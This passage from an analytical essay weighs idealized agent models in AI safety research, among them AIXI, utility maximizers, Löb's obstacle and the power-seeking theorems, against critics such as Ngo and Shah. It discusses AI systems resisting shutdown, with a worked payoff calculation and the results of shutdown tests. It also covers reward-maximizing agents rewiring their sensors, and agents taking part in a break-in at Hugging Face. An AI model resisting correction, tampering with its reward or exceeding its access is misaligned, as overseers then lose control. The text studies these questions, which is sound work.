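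The second predator–prey model becomes the first if the limit on prey is infinitely large, and the third becomes the second if predators can eat without limit. The agent models are similarly related. Wentworth's committee consists of utility maximizers, active inference becomes utility maximization when we remove one term, and Ngo designed his theory to combine two of the others. In the versions used for the table, all four also assume that thinking uses no resources and that the agent can foresee the effects of its plans.

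The character predictor is independent of the other four models because its supporters started from the way developers train language models. It is also the only one of the five that doesn't support the theorem about options, so the agreement among the other four is weak evidence about a trained network. The theorem's mathematics is sound, but the table doesn't show whether networks have the structure it needs.

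A defender of the theorem could reply that developers no longer train networks only to predict text. Reinforcement learning also rewards them for finishing long tasks, and a network that threw away useful tools would score badly. This may have given current systems a tendency to compare plans whatever character they are playing. The argument is plausible, and because it is about training, it would add a kind of support that another variation on the maximizer couldn't.

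### A kind of idealization or a collection of rivals

Walmsley (2018) argues in *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization* that Weisberg's third category, multiple-models idealization, misdescribes how climate scientists combine models and shouldn't count as a kind of idealization at all. One reason to agree is that an idealization is a false assumption in a model, whereas keeping several models is a way of using them. Each model still contains its own false assumptions, which someone could have introduced for Galilean or minimalist reasons. If Walmsley is right, a theorist can't justify assuming free computation just by pointing out that other theorists assume something different.

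People also differ in why they keep several models. In *Model Pluralism*, Veit (2019) describes a view, taken from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, that scientists may pursue several theories at once to divide up the search for the right one. On that view, the variety should eventually disappear. Veit thinks it should stay, because scientists need several models for almost any single aspect of a phenomenon.

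Most agent theorists sound more like Kitcher. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth describes the ideal agent as a limiting case that real agents approach, and takes the mismatch between markets and the theory as a strong hint that something is wrong with the mathematics. When the contract argument convinced him, he moved back towards the single-maximizer model. Ngo wants one theory that would apply at every scale, from parts of a mind to whole societies. Both hope to replace the present models, so neither is relying on Weisberg's third reason for keeping a false model.

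To make that case for agent models, a theorist would have to show that each one serves some purpose better than the others. The character model might be best at predicting how a chatbot will react to a change of wording, and the maximizer at predicting which tools an agent will use in a long programming task with a clear test of success. Researchers could check this by using each model to predict the same network's behaviour on both kinds of task. If one were more accurate on both, there would be little reason to keep using the other for that network.

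## Ideal agents as conceptual groundwork

Some agent theorists, who call their field agent foundations, think people lack the concepts to say clearly what an agent is, or what it would mean for an agent to accept correction. They think theorems about ideal agents can supply those concepts, and they aren't yet trying to predict how a network will behave. On this view, a model of an impossible agent is worth having if it clears up a confusion.

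### Poe, Shannon and perfect chess

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, calls the method unbounded analysis. An unbounded solution is a program that would solve a problem given unlimited computing power, while a bounded solution runs on a real computer.

His main example is chess. In 1836 the Mechanical Turk, a cabinet that seemed to play chess by clockwork, was a sensation in the United States. Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued in an essay that a person was hiding inside, and he thought he could prove it without looking inside. Poe wrote that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, so wheels and gears can carry it out, but that no chess move follows necessarily from the position, and the opponent may do anything. He concluded that no machine could play chess.

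In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described a program that plays chess perfectly. Since a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, the number of possible games is finite. The program goes through all of them and works backwards from the final positions. A position is won if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won position, and otherwise drawn. The program handles the opponent's freedom to choose moves, which Poe thought no machine could do, by checking every reply.

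Shannon estimated that a typical chess game has about 10^120 possible continuations. A computer that examined 10^18 of them a second would need more than 10^94 years to get through them all. He therefore also suggested practical shortcuts, such as looking a few moves ahead and counting the pieces. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years later, in 1997.

Alpha-beta pruning was one of the new ideas programmers needed in those years. Suppose White has found a move that guarantees a draw and is now considering a second move. If Black has one winning reply to the second move, White can reject that move without looking at Black's other replies. With 35 legal moves in every position and a search eight half-moves deep, this can reduce the number of final positions from about 2 trillion to about 3 million without making the choice any worse. Alpha-beta pruning works by skipping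 parts of the tree of possible games, so nobody could have invented it before thinking of the tree. This is good evidence that Shannon's program, though impossible to run, helped people build working ones.

Yudkowsky concludes that someone who can't solve a problem even with unlimited computing power is confused about the problem, and certainly can't solve it with less. Neural networks complicate this, because trained networks can hold a conversation even though nobody specified how to do it. People do know how to write the training program, so his rule is still literally true, but they have built things that work without understanding how they work.

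A defender can answer that training succeeds where someone can score the results. Developers can score a conversation, but they can't safely score what an AI would do if it had the power to overrule them. Yudkowsky complains that nobody could write a program for a trustworthy AI even if they had an impossibly large computer to run it on.

### Agents that approve their successors

Unbounded analysis can go wrong by assuming away the hard part of a problem. One of Yudkowsky's examples is an agent that designs a successor, perhaps by rewriting itself, and wants the successor to keep its goals. A theorist could suppose that the agent simulates the successor exactly and checks everything it would do. This makes the problem easy, but it requires the agent to be bigger than its successor. Each generation would then have to be smaller than the last, whereas the interesting case is an agent that builds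 something more capable than itself.

Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves, or they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. They still had good reasons to expect it to play well. A useful theory would explain how an agent can trust a successor in the same way, without predicting its specific actions. Yudkowsky treats a paper that was too easy to write as a warning sign that it simplified away something important. He recommends stating exactly what the simplification removed and making that a requirement for the next attempt.

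The next attempt uses agents that reason in formal logic and act only when they have proved that an action is safe. To approve a successor that reasons by the same rules, the agent must prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, is an obstacle to this proof. A consistent system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only for statements S that it can already prove. In the simplest versions, the agent can therefore trust only successors that reason by weaker rules, and the rules get weaker with every generation.

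These agents are as unrealistic as the ones that simulate their successors, but in this case the simplification exposed a difficulty. Yudkowsky admits that the difficulty may come from using logic and might not affect agents that reason with probabilities. Anyone who thinks so now has the specific task of showing how probabilities remove it.

A theorist can also hide the hard part of a problem in a term that nobody knows how to calculate. To stop AIXI from dropping an anvil on its own computer, she might add a term to its equation for "the value of all effects on the agent's hardware". The equation would then no longer be an unbounded solution, because a programmer wouldn't know how to write code for that term. Wyeth's repair of AIXI avoids this fault because it specifies what the agent computes in each cycle.

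Yudkowsky recommends trying to outline the program as a check. He concedes that this is a weaker check than running it, and that some errors are more likely to go unnoticed in a theory nobody can run.

### Machines that nobody has built yet

Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, defend research on AIXI-like agents by comparing it with older work on machines that were possible but not yet buildable. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that the laws of physics allow writing the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin. In 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an even smaller area. The engineer Eric Drexler called this kind of reasoning exploratory engineering. Other examples are the study of spaceflight before Sputnik and the design of algorithms for quantum computers.

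This standard is stricter than Yudkowsky's. Muehlhauser and Hibbard exclude AIXI because it is uncomputable and so can't be built, and they rely on computable variants instead. They cite Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who showed in 2011 that several kinds of advanced agents would take control of their own inputs to get more reward. For example, a cleaning robot that only maximizes reward, and gets 0.6 an hour for cleaning, would rewire its sensor if the sensor would then report 1 an hour. Hibbard showed in 2012 that an agent can avoid this if it has some advance knowledge of its environment and its utility depends on its own model of the world. Such a robot would expect the floor to stay dirty if it rewired the sensor, so it would keep cleaning.

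Orseau and Ring also found that when the environment can alter an agent's memory, a very simple agent that acts at random sometimes does better than the most intelligent deterministic agent. Muehlhauser and Hibbard compare such findings to Butler Lampson's 1973 paper on how to stop a program from leaking the data it handles, which gave computer security researchers a problem to work on.

Feynman's conclusion was safer than Ring and Orseau's because physical law applies to every pin. Their theorem covers only agents that maximize a reward signal, and a trained network may not adopt its reward as a goal. The theorem gives engineers something to check for in trained networks, but they can't use it to predict how often they will find it.

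### Models of things that need not exist

Rohwer and Rice propose a fourth kind of idealization, hypothetical pattern idealization, which does not even require that anyone could build the system being modeled. Their main example comes from biology. Animals of the same species often settle disputes without serious fighting, and many biologists explained this restraint as good for the species. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price asked whether natural selection acting on individuals could also produce it.

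In their model, now called the Hawk-Dove game, Hawks fight until they win or get hurt, and Doves retreat from anyone who fights. If the prize adds 4 to a player's payoff and an injury subtracts 10, two Hawks each get (4 − 10)/2 = −3 on average. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets 4 and the Dove gets nothing, and two Doves get 2 each. If 40% of the population are Hawks, a Hawk averages 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2, and a Dove averages 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Neither type does better, so the mixture is stable, and only 16% of contests are between two Hawks.

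The model assumes an infinite population of animals that reproduce asexually and meet at random, and no real animals live like this. Rohwer and Rice argue that it neither explains restraint in any actual species nor is meant to. It shows that selection on individuals could lead to restraint, which biologists had doubted. They call such a model explanatory, though not itself an explanation. Adding facts about elk wouldn't improve it, because the question was about what is possible across many species.

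This fits some agent theory better than any of Weisberg's three kinds. Petersen's agent refutes the claim that gaps in an agent's preferences always make it exploitable, whether or not anyone builds such an agent. Shannon's program refutes Poe in the same way. One imaginary case is enough to refute a claim of impossibility, provided its false assumptions aren't the point in dispute. Unlimited computing power is a fair assumption against Poe, who thought machinery couldn't play chess even in principle, but not against someone who doubted that a machine could ever play perfectly within a human lifetime.

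Such a case can show only that something is possible. A biologist can't learn from the Hawk-Dove game how many species evolved restraint this way, and Petersen's agent has the same limit. Rohwer and Rice also require some connection between the imaginary case and the real world, although they think the right connection varies with the modeller's purpose.

### The ideal as a standard

An ideal agent can also be a standard that real agents should try to meet, in which case it seems not to matter that it describes them inaccurately. The philosopher Mark Colyvan objects that many supposed norms of rationality are really simplifications, like the physicist's assumption that a fluid can't be compressed.

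Beck and Jahn (2021), in *Normative Models and Their Success*, use his distinction to sort the axioms of expected-utility theory. They find that only transitivity can confidently be called a real requirement on how to choose. Philosophers dispute independence, while completeness and continuity are mostly mathematical conveniences. If Beck and Jahn are right, gaps in a network's preferences aren't necessarily mistakes, and the fact that an ideal agent has no such gaps doesn't show that someone should fix them.

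Describing an ideal doesn't give anyone a reason to live up to it. Beck and Jahn point out that Machiavelli's description of an ideal prince isn't a reason to behave like one. They tentatively suggest that a normative model gets its authority from cases where people already know the right choice, and extends the pattern to cases where they don't. For example, a doctor might fit a utility function to a patient's clear judgements about simple treatments, then use it for a complicated choice. The model's authority is only modest, because if it contradicts one of the patient's firm judgements, the model may need changing.

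Perfect logic raises a similar problem. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, some epistemologists doubt that people ought to have completely consistent beliefs, because nobody could check their beliefs for consistency. Roussos (2021), in *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling*, treats perfect logical knowledge as a modelling assumption and would judge the model by whether it serves a particular purpose. Theorists can also correct these models by removing idealizations, much as Galilean idealizers do. Weirich (2018), in *Change in the Decision Sciences*, describes normative models of choice that become more general in this way.

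The choice of purpose matters a great deal for AI safety. Expected-utility theory sets a standard for pursuing any goal efficiently. People who want an AI that accepts correction may need a different ideal, and Thornley's proposal to deliberately give agents preferential gaps departs from the usual one.

### Altair's case for working without experiments

In *Agent foundations* (2025), Alex Altair of Dovetail defends this research. He says the field studies something in the real world, but almost entirely by proving theorems, so it is not quite mathematics and not quite science. He spends his time reading mathematics and pacing around, and says he has never felt that he needed to run an experiment next.

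Altair says he can't experiment on powerful agents because they don't exist, and creating one to study would be too dangerous. He doesn't think experiments on current models would help either, because they don't display the phenomenon he wants to understand. A chemist needs data because everyday observation fits many theories of matter. He thinks people in AI already know the underlying laws, which are the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms they wrote, but lack "understanding of the information we already have".

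His model is the theory of computability. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If there were such a program, somebody could write a second program that uses it to predict whether the second program itself will stop, and then does the opposite, so the prediction would always be wrong. The proof needed no experiment, and it applies to every computer built since. People also designed programming languages capable of any computation before they built computers that could run them.

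Altair doesn't think pure thought is always enough. He says Archimedes couldn't have developed this theory because nothing in his life pointed him towards the idea of a computing machine. He thinks Charles Babbage's contemporaries could have, and that people today have seen enough agents to be in a similar position.

### Replies to Altair

The longest reply, by a now-anonymous commenter, objects that people remember the elegant abstractions that turned out to be useful and forget the far larger number that didn't. Einstein's confidence in relativity before the evidence arrived is famous partly because such cases are rare. Another commenter, aysja, answers that most experiments also lead nowhere, and that concepts such as Turing machines and information theory account for a large share of scientific progress. The first commenter replies that most of those ideas succeeded because scientists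 tested them, corrected them and threw out the failures. Both sides are right about their examples, but the history isn't evidence for theorizing without ever testing anything, and Altair says he doesn't plan to do that.

The critic also points out that evidence about agents is available, since humans and current AI models are both agents to some extent, and the models are easy to study. If a theory applies to neither, it is hard to see why anyone should trust it about the first really powerful systems. Nate Showell compares the field to string theory, which concerns energies that no laboratory can reach. Altair replied that he wants a general theory of agency that can make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. He has worked on it for more than three years and doesn't yet have a theory whose claims are strong enough to check.

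In the same discussion, Wyeth gave a modest example of testing the theory behind AIXI against evidence. He had predicted from the theory that language models would imitate AIXI's universal predictor fairly well without special training, and he reported that they apparently do. He called the connection very loose.

Computation may also be an unusually tidy subject. In the 1930s Alonzo Church, Kurt Gödel and Turing gave very different definitions of computation, and within a few years mathematicians had proved that they all define the same functions. This was strong evidence that they had found a real concept. Models of agents haven't converged like this. For instance, modeling a capable agent as a single maximizer requires it to have one stable utility function, while modeling it as a committee does not.

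Mateusz Bagiński, another commenter, thinks agents might turn out to be more like ecosystems or cities, where knowing the laws isn't enough to predict what will happen. In such fields, observation often comes before theory. For example, biologists found that an animal 10,000 times heavier than another uses only about 1,000 times as much energy, and Geoffrey West and colleagues later derived this pattern from the geometry of networks such as blood vessels.

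Altair also wrote that Turing wanted to understand computation to build better computers. Two commenters replied that Turing was solving a problem in pure mathematics and that his practical work came later, and Altair accepted that he might be wrong. The correction partly supports Altair's argument, since the theory did come before the machines. But Turing wasn't trying to prepare for a danger, so his success is weak evidence about whether theorists can find the concepts they need on a deadline.

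Some people in the field doubt that agency is confusing. *We are confused about agency* compares it to biological life, which has some general principles, such as evolution, and many different mechanisms. On this view, statistics, economics and computer science already supply most of the concepts, and the real confusions are narrower, such as what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it. One commenter objected that a theory of agents with limited resources should become the theory of ideal agents as their resources increase, which suggests that a clean general theory exists. The reply was that this tells us what such a theory would look like if it existed, but doesn't show that it exists.

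### Long-running agents in 2026

Altair wrote in August 2025 that powerful agents don't exist. That was before the break-in at Hugging Face, and AI systems can now handle longer software tasks than they could then.

If a powerful agent means one that people couldn't stop, Altair's premise probably still holds. But his case against experiments on existing models also depends on those models not displaying the phenomenon, which is harder to believe of agents that plan for hours, work around obstacles and take up a goal that no human set. Altair gave the fraction of AI systems that will show instrumental convergence as an example of an open question. Nobody can work out that fraction from the laws of computation alone, because it depends on what training does.

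Experiments on these systems could also help with the concepts by revealing problems that someone thinking about a single chess robot might never notice. The agents in the break-in included many copies of the same kind of network, and they passed a goal to one another in messages. A theorist could count each running copy, the network, or the whole group as the agent, and each choice gives a different answer to whether "the agent" kept its goal. Most ideal-agent models don't help because they begin with one agent whose goal is already fixed.

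Altair could still reply that a definition that fits today's networks, which are trained on human text, might not fit later systems, just as a zoologist who had seen only birds might think that every animal has feathers. That is a reason to study other kinds of agents as well, including people, but not to ignore the systems that exist.

### What would count as success

Conceptual groundwork makes no forecasts, so it can't be judged by their accuracy. One clear test is whether it provides a program for something people could previously only talk about. Shannon did this for perfect chess, and logical induction did something similar for uncertainty about mathematics. Nobody has done it for an agent that reliably accepts correction. A program for such an agent would be a major success however slowly it ran, as long as it didn't assume away the agent's reasons to resist.

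Agreement between independent definitions would be another good sign, as it was for computation, and so would a change in what engineers do. In a conversation with a colleague named Elizabeth, Altair considers the idea that a field has a paradigm when people generally agree that its methods solve problems. By that measure, agent foundations doesn't have a paradigm yet, since even its researchers disagree about which problems its methods have solved.

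Failure would be harder to recognize, because a theorist can always ask for more time. Signs of it would include a growing number of conflicting definitions, or new theorems that all assume away the same hard part of the problem. A correct theorem can also be about the wrong concept. Theorists can test for this by applying a definition to cases they already understand. If a definition of goal-directedness includes Shah's randomly twitching robot, it doesn't capture what people mean by the word.

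The chess example is also a reason not to expect quick results. The 47 years came after Shannon's solution, when people already knew exactly what they were trying to approximate. Even if theorists specified a safe agent tomorrow, engineers might still need decades to build one that runs on real computers.

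## Arguments that assume different kinds of idealization

Someone who uses an ideal-agent model to argue that a capable AI will resist being switched off could be making any of five claims, depending on why they accept the model's false assumptions. A finding that refutes one of these claims may have no bearing on another.

| Kind of claim | What the sentence means | A finding that would refute it | An objection that misses it |
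|---|---|---|---|
| Galilean | Ideal agents resist shutdown, and AI systems will resist more as they get closer to the ideal | Resistance disappears when theorists add realistic limits to the model, or doesn't rise as systems improve | No network has unlimited computing power |
| Minimalist | Planning towards a goal is what produces resistance | Networks that plan equally well resist or comply because of something the model omits | The model leaves out how the network works inside |
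| Multiple-models | For questions about shutdown, the utility maximizer is the best of several conflicting models | Another model, such as the character predictor, forecasts shutdown behaviour better | The maximizer contradicts the character predictor |
| As-if | The AI will act as though it wanted to stay on, whatever happens inside it | The AI lets people switch it off in the circumstances that the forecast covers | The network contains no utility function |
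| Groundwork | Any agent that pursues a goal has a reason to resist, so a definition of a compliant agent has to remove that reason | Someone describes an agent that pursues a goal and has no such reason | Today's chatbots usually comply when asked |

The Galilean claim is the easiest to check with arithmetic. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 to an agent, being off is worth 0, and preventing a shutdown takes effort that subtracts 2. An ideal agent whose plans always work gains 8 by resisting. If its plan works 60% of the time, it still gains 4, but at 10% it loses 1. After this correction, the prediction that the agent will resist holds only when the chance of success is above 20%. Evidence that real plans sometimes fail therefore doesn't undermine the claim unless resistance would nearly always fail.

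The same evidence can matter much more to one claim than to another. In the shutdown tests on language models, clearer instructions removed most of the resistance. This counts against an as-if forecaster who expected resistance whatever the instructions were, and against the minimalist, whose model omits the wording of the request. It doesn't count against the groundwork claim, because an agent can have a reason to resist and a stronger reason to obey. A more serious challenge to that claim is Thornley's proposed agent, which has a preferential gap between early and late shutdown.

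### Momentum and fitness

In real disputes, people seldom say which claim they are making. According to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*, Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018 for a mindset in which intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. A 2-kilogram ball moving at 3 metres per second has a momentum of 6 kilogram-metres per second, whatever it is made of. No simple formula gives an animal's fitness from its traits. A dark moth may survive well on sooty trees and badly on pale ones, so a biologist has to describe the whole animal and its surroundings. Ngo expected intelligence to be as messy as fitness, and this was a large part of his scepticism about agent foundations.

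Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, reviewed Ngo's essay in 2020 and said that his position didn't depend on whether rationality was more like fitness or momentum. He thought it was closer to fitness, but that a theory of it was still worth having. Biologists can't write down an organism's fitness function, but they still need the theory of evolution. He described his side as thinking that "biologists should want to invent evolution", and the critics as thinking that biologists could do without it.

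Ngo then restated his objection by comparing intelligence to evolutionary fitness. Mathematicians had studied agents in the limit of increasing intelligence, much as Einstein imagined what happens near the speed of light. Ngo thought that a theorist who started from organisms that live forever or have infinitely many children probably wouldn't have discovered evolution, and that it isn't clear "perfect fitness" means anything. He suspected that perfect rationality has the same problems.

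Demski replied that his field is "basically not about trying to take the limit of perfect rationality". The field inherited that ideal from decision theory, and its researchers "start with idealized rationality and try to drag it down to Earth". He gave logical induction as an example.

Ngo had thought the field was making something like a minimalist claim, that the ideal agent already captures what matters about real ones, whereas Demski defended a Galilean programme. Distinguishing the two kinds of idealization resolves the disagreement about messiness, because Demski never denied that real agents are messy. Ngo's next objection, that correcting an incoherent starting point won't get anyone far, still stands. He added that if AIXI wasn't useful to study, AIXItl probably wasn't either, though he admitted knowing almost nothing about AIXItl. Demski also thought AIXItl was the wrong sort of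 correction, and compared it to forcing "an uncomputable peg into a computable hole". He preferred logical induction because making the ideal computable there had also solved new problems.

Neither kind fits everyone in the field. Another researcher commented that there is no true rationality or true decision theory "out there in the world", and that he works on agent foundations because he is still confused about agency. This is a groundwork claim, and Ngo's comparison with momentum doesn't affect it.

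### How precise a theory has to be

Rohin Shah accepted that people could learn more about ideal agents. He was less sure that this would help them understand the AI systems they build, and he doubted that it would happen in time to affect real ones. He asked whether a theory of rationality could be precise enough for engineers to build on. Programmers can write "x + y" without thinking about how the chip does addition, because the answer is almost always right. That reliability lets them build a search engine on top of many such layers. Shah thought that an imprecise theory supports conclusions one level above it, but not two or more. He put real AI systems at least two levels above the theories that agent foundations was likely to produce.

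Daniel Filan, another participant, offered management theory as a counterexample. It is far from exact, but good management advice seems to make companies more productive. Shah counted this as building one level up. Filan agreed that errors multiply as levels accumulate, but pointed out that designers can allow for them, just as computers are designed to keep working when single transistors fail. If each of ten levels works 90% of the time, all ten work together only 35% of the time. If each level has three independent parts that each work 90% of the time, and uses the majority result, the level works 97% of the time and all ten work together 75% of the time. Engineers using this method need to know roughly how often each part fails, and nobody has such a figure for a theory of rationality applied to a neural network.

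Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning agents, didn't think exact prediction was the right test for a theory of intelligence. She compared such a theory to complexity theory, which studies how much computing different problems need. If solving a problem with n items takes 2^n steps, then 20 items take about a million steps and 60 take about 10^18. This doesn't predict what any particular program will do, but it gives a programmer reason not to look for an exact solution with 60 items. She also pointed to cryptography, where theorists can't prove everything but have reduced the security of many protocols to a small number of well-studied conjectures.

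Demski agreed that Shah's question about precision was the crux of their disagreement. They found this crux by asking what engineers could do with the theory, without classifying their models. *Something like realism about rationality* distinguishes Ngo's doubt that a neat theory of rationality exists from Shah's doubt that having one would help to align AI. It adds that even a precise theory may be hard to apply to AI systems built without it, which include all current language models.

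Filan concluded in his review that he, Shah and Demski had argued at length partly because they understood "realism" differently. Shah took denying realism to mean that the theory would be about as exact as the theory of liberalism, while Demski had in mind something like population genetics. This supports the suspicion that people in these debates talk past each other, but here the misunderstanding was over a word for precision, not over kinds of idealization.

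Ngo has since changed his mind, so the dispute was not only a misunderstanding. He says he now endorses something "very close to what I was calling 'rationality realism'", and he wants people to treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he adds that evidence from economics and politics could improve technical work on AI.

### Spherical cows

Ngo also argued with Alexander Turner about the theorems on power-seeking, and told him that "thinking about optimal policies at all is misguided". He gave the example of the optimal policy for a human, which would be the best possible arrangement of neurons for leaving descendants. People with that arrangement would probably be born knowing enormous amounts. Knowing this doesn't help predict what actual people do.

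Turner replied that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably approach the optimal policy, though he acknowledged that the proofs cover only tabular methods. He compared the theorems to a physicist's spherical cow, arguing that someone who starts with a sphere and then works out which differences from a real cow matter is better off than someone who refuses to think about spheres.

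Ngo answered that a simple, abstract model isn't necessarily useful. In his version of the joke, the physicist can model the cow as a sphere only by making it infinitely heavy. The model then predicts that the cow swallows the bottom of the hill like a black hole, although it seems to predict that the cow rolls downhill. He thought optimal policies had the same fault, because an optimal policy is a cheat sheet rather than a skill, though the two look alike in very simple cases. A perfect player of noughts and crosses could look up its moves in a table of 5,478 positions. Chess has more than 10^40 positions, so a strong chess program has to choose its moves in some other way, and what is true of such a table may not be true of the program.

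Turner and Ngo both read the model as a Galilean idealization. Turner expected the ideal to be a good first approximation, while Ngo thought it was a misleading limit, like Norton's infinite cylinder. Identifying the kind of idealization therefore does not resolve their disagreement.

Turner also had an argument that didn't require agents to be optimal. He couldn't say how Garry Kasparov would open a game, but he could confidently predict that Kasparov wouldn't let him force checkmate in two moves. Similarly, he argued, if we can see that most goals go better when the agent stays on, a more intelligent agent can see it too. This comes closer to a minimalist claim, because it assumes only that capable agents won't overlook what we notice. Ngo objected that the goals an agent learns may be very different from its reward function. Training might be good at producing agents that follow rules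 and bad at producing agents that plan for outcomes. If so, agents could do well on almost any reward without trying to stay on.

Turner later added a note to the discussion, saying that Ngo had been "very right" and that not listening to him was a serious error that had made Turner's work "way less impactful". He still found the theorems interesting, but thought they were about "internal utility functions over an internal planning ontology". That is, they could apply to a network containing a planner that represents possible futures in its own terms and scores them.

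Turner's revision keeps the mathematics of the 2021 theorems but applies them to something different. They were originally meant to describe policies that do best on the rewards designers choose. They now concern whatever planning goes on inside a network, and someone has to look there to find out whether they apply. They wouldn't apply to a network that turned out to be one of Ngo's rule-followers, without any planner. The revision also makes the connection between training and behaviour a separate question, which the theorems don't address.

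### Designing agents and describing them

Wentworth thought that many of his disagreements with Demski came from their different goals. In *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?*, he distinguishes researchers who want to design an artificial agent from those who want to describe existing agents, such as bacteria, markets and people. Designers need existence proofs, which show that at least one system has certain properties, while researchers describing existing agents need characterizations, which show that every system with certain properties also has others. Petersen's construction of an agent that has gaps in its preferences and still avoids sure losses is an existence proof. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is a characterization, because it applies to every agent that satisfies the axioms.

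Researchers who want to design agents look for the strongest properties they can get, even if most agents lack them. Those who want to describe agents try to cover as many as possible, and accept weak properties as long as they are realistic. Wentworth considers logical induction a major step forward in design, although cats and bacteria probably don't have logical inductors inside them. He sees both kinds of research as necessary, because an AI has to be able to work out what people want, which requires a description of people, and has to keep its goals while it changes and copies itself, which is a design problem.

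In *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency*, the alignment researcher mattmacdermott (2023) calls the two branches normative and descriptive, and sums up the normative one as "The Hunt for Embedded AIXI". The most ambitious normative hope was to understand ideal agency well enough to build a safe AI by hand, but mattmacdermott thinks that rapid progress in conventional AI has left too little time for this. The most ambitious descriptive hope is to take the weights of a network, or a cell-by-cell model of a squirrel, and read off its goals and its picture of the world. This would probably let researchers check whether an AI's goals were safe.

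The commenter DragonGod objected that normative research is largely misguided. On this view, a theory of safety has to start from descriptions of real systems, and theories built without data will mostly fail to describe reality. DragonGod also suspected that expected-utility maximization is "anti-natural" to intelligent behaviour in our universe.

DragonGod's criticism doesn't apply to design, because someone who proves that a certain agent could exist isn't describing a real one. When another commenter mentioned a paper in which describing agents is a much stronger version of building them, mattmacdermott answered that writing a perfect chess algorithm is "just a different task" from summarising how an arbitrary algorithm plays. People could attempt the summary without knowing the rules of chess. But the criticism does apply to anyone who uses the designer's theorems to predict what trained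 networks will do.

Classifying the models by kind of idealization resolves much of this argument. Demski mainly wants existence proofs and corrections of an ideal, while Wentworth mainly wants a few features that real agents share, so both can be right about their own models. They may still disagree about which work more people should do.

### What remains in dispute

With these misunderstandings cleared up, at least three disagreements remain. One is whether perfect rationality is a coherent limit. Ngo described an argument with a friend who thought that contradictory preferences would break the mind of anyone intelligent enough. Ngo answered that a much smarter mind might still be an odd collection of parts, and that there may be "no canonical way to 'scale me up'". Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. Dropping any one preference leaves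 a consistent ranking, but each of the three resulting rankings has a different fruit at the top. An idealized version of this person would need a rule for choosing among them, and it isn't obvious that more intelligence would provide one.

Kosoy expected the limit to be simple, since she regards the general theory of rationality as even more fundamental than physics. A commenter pointed out that better algorithms are often more complicated. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. A less obvious method takes about n^2.8, or roughly a quarter as many steps when n = 1,000, ignoring constant factors. Methods that come closer to n² are far more complicated. Kosoy answered that a theory could still describe how performance depends on the length of the algorithm, even if the sequence of improvements never ends. If she is right, there can be a good theory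 of intelligence even if there is no perfect agent.

People also disagree about whether corrections to an ideal converge on anything real. In the discussion of Ngo's essay, a commenter, Villiam, imagined two groups of early astronomers. One assumes that planets move in circles, and the other insists that nature is too complicated for any such rule. Villiam argued that the first group's successors will eventually find the true orbits, after adding corrections and finally giving up the circles. Ngo replied that planets are unusually easy to describe with equations, and that investors learn more about why startups succeed from experience than they would from elegant formulas. Seven years later, the anonymous critic in the discussion of *Agent foundations* quoted this exchange against Altair.

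Astronomers' corrections converged partly because they had good measurements. Johannes Kepler abandoned a circular theory of Mars because it disagreed with Tycho Brahe's observations by 8 minutes of arc, about a quarter of the Moon's apparent width. Agent theorists rarely have a comparable measurement for checking whether a correction has helped. One possible test is for two teams to start from different ideals, such as AIXI and a committee, and correct each for the same known limits of a network. If the teams' predictions about that network moved closer to each other and to its actual behaviour, the corrections would be converging.

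The remaining disagreement is about how to use limited research effort. Shah found the question of what makes animals fit fascinating, but thought that someone who wants to know how antidepressants work should study animals that take antidepressants. Demski believed that people might well build powerful AI without understanding it, but that making it safe with high confidence would require better theory. The choice of strategy depends heavily on how suddenly AI becomes dangerous. Shah conceded that the experimental strategy would look worse if researchers had to get everything right before one sudden jump, because they couldn't learn from earlier mistakes, but he still wouldn't be convinced that the theoretical strategy was right.

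People can also rate the theory highly and still want others to work on something else. *My research agenda in agent foundations* argues that one more person would do more good by helping to slow down AI than by joining the field. Its author stays in the field because of a personal advantage in theoretical work.

### Changing the purpose after the evidence arrives

Arguments can be hard to sort by kind of idealization because one model can serve several purposes at once. For Demski, logical induction both corrects an ideal and clarifies a concept. Wentworth says that the theories of ideal and existing agents share most of their hard problems, including how an agent can model a world larger than itself. Such theorists shouldn't have to pick a single purpose, but each purpose needs its own support. The proof for logical induction is enough to show that sensible uncertainty about mathematics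 is possible, but someone who uses logical induction to predict a network's guesses about mathematics has to compare the predictions with the guesses.

The classification could also help people avoid criticism. A defender could use the last column of the table above, which lists objections that miss, as a list of excuses. Suppose a theorist forecasts that next year's AI agents will resist shutdown, and they don't. She can say the ideal agent was a first approximation that needs correcting. If the corrections don't help, she can say she only wanted to clarify a concept. Each reply might be reasonable, but together they mean no evidence could count against her. Altair's anonymous critic similarly complained that a theorist who can't think of a relevant experiment has "precisely zero means" of discovering that the theory is inappropriate.

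Turner also changed the purpose of his theorems after criticism, but he said publicly that his earlier view was wrong and stopped using the theorems to draw conclusions about optimal policies for a reward function. The theorist in the example should likewise give up any claim that depended on the purpose she has abandoned. If her ideal agent now only clarifies a concept, she can't keep citing it as a reason to expect resistance the year after. She could also write down in advance which result would make her drop the forecast, such as no rise in resistance between two generations of agents given the same task and instructions.
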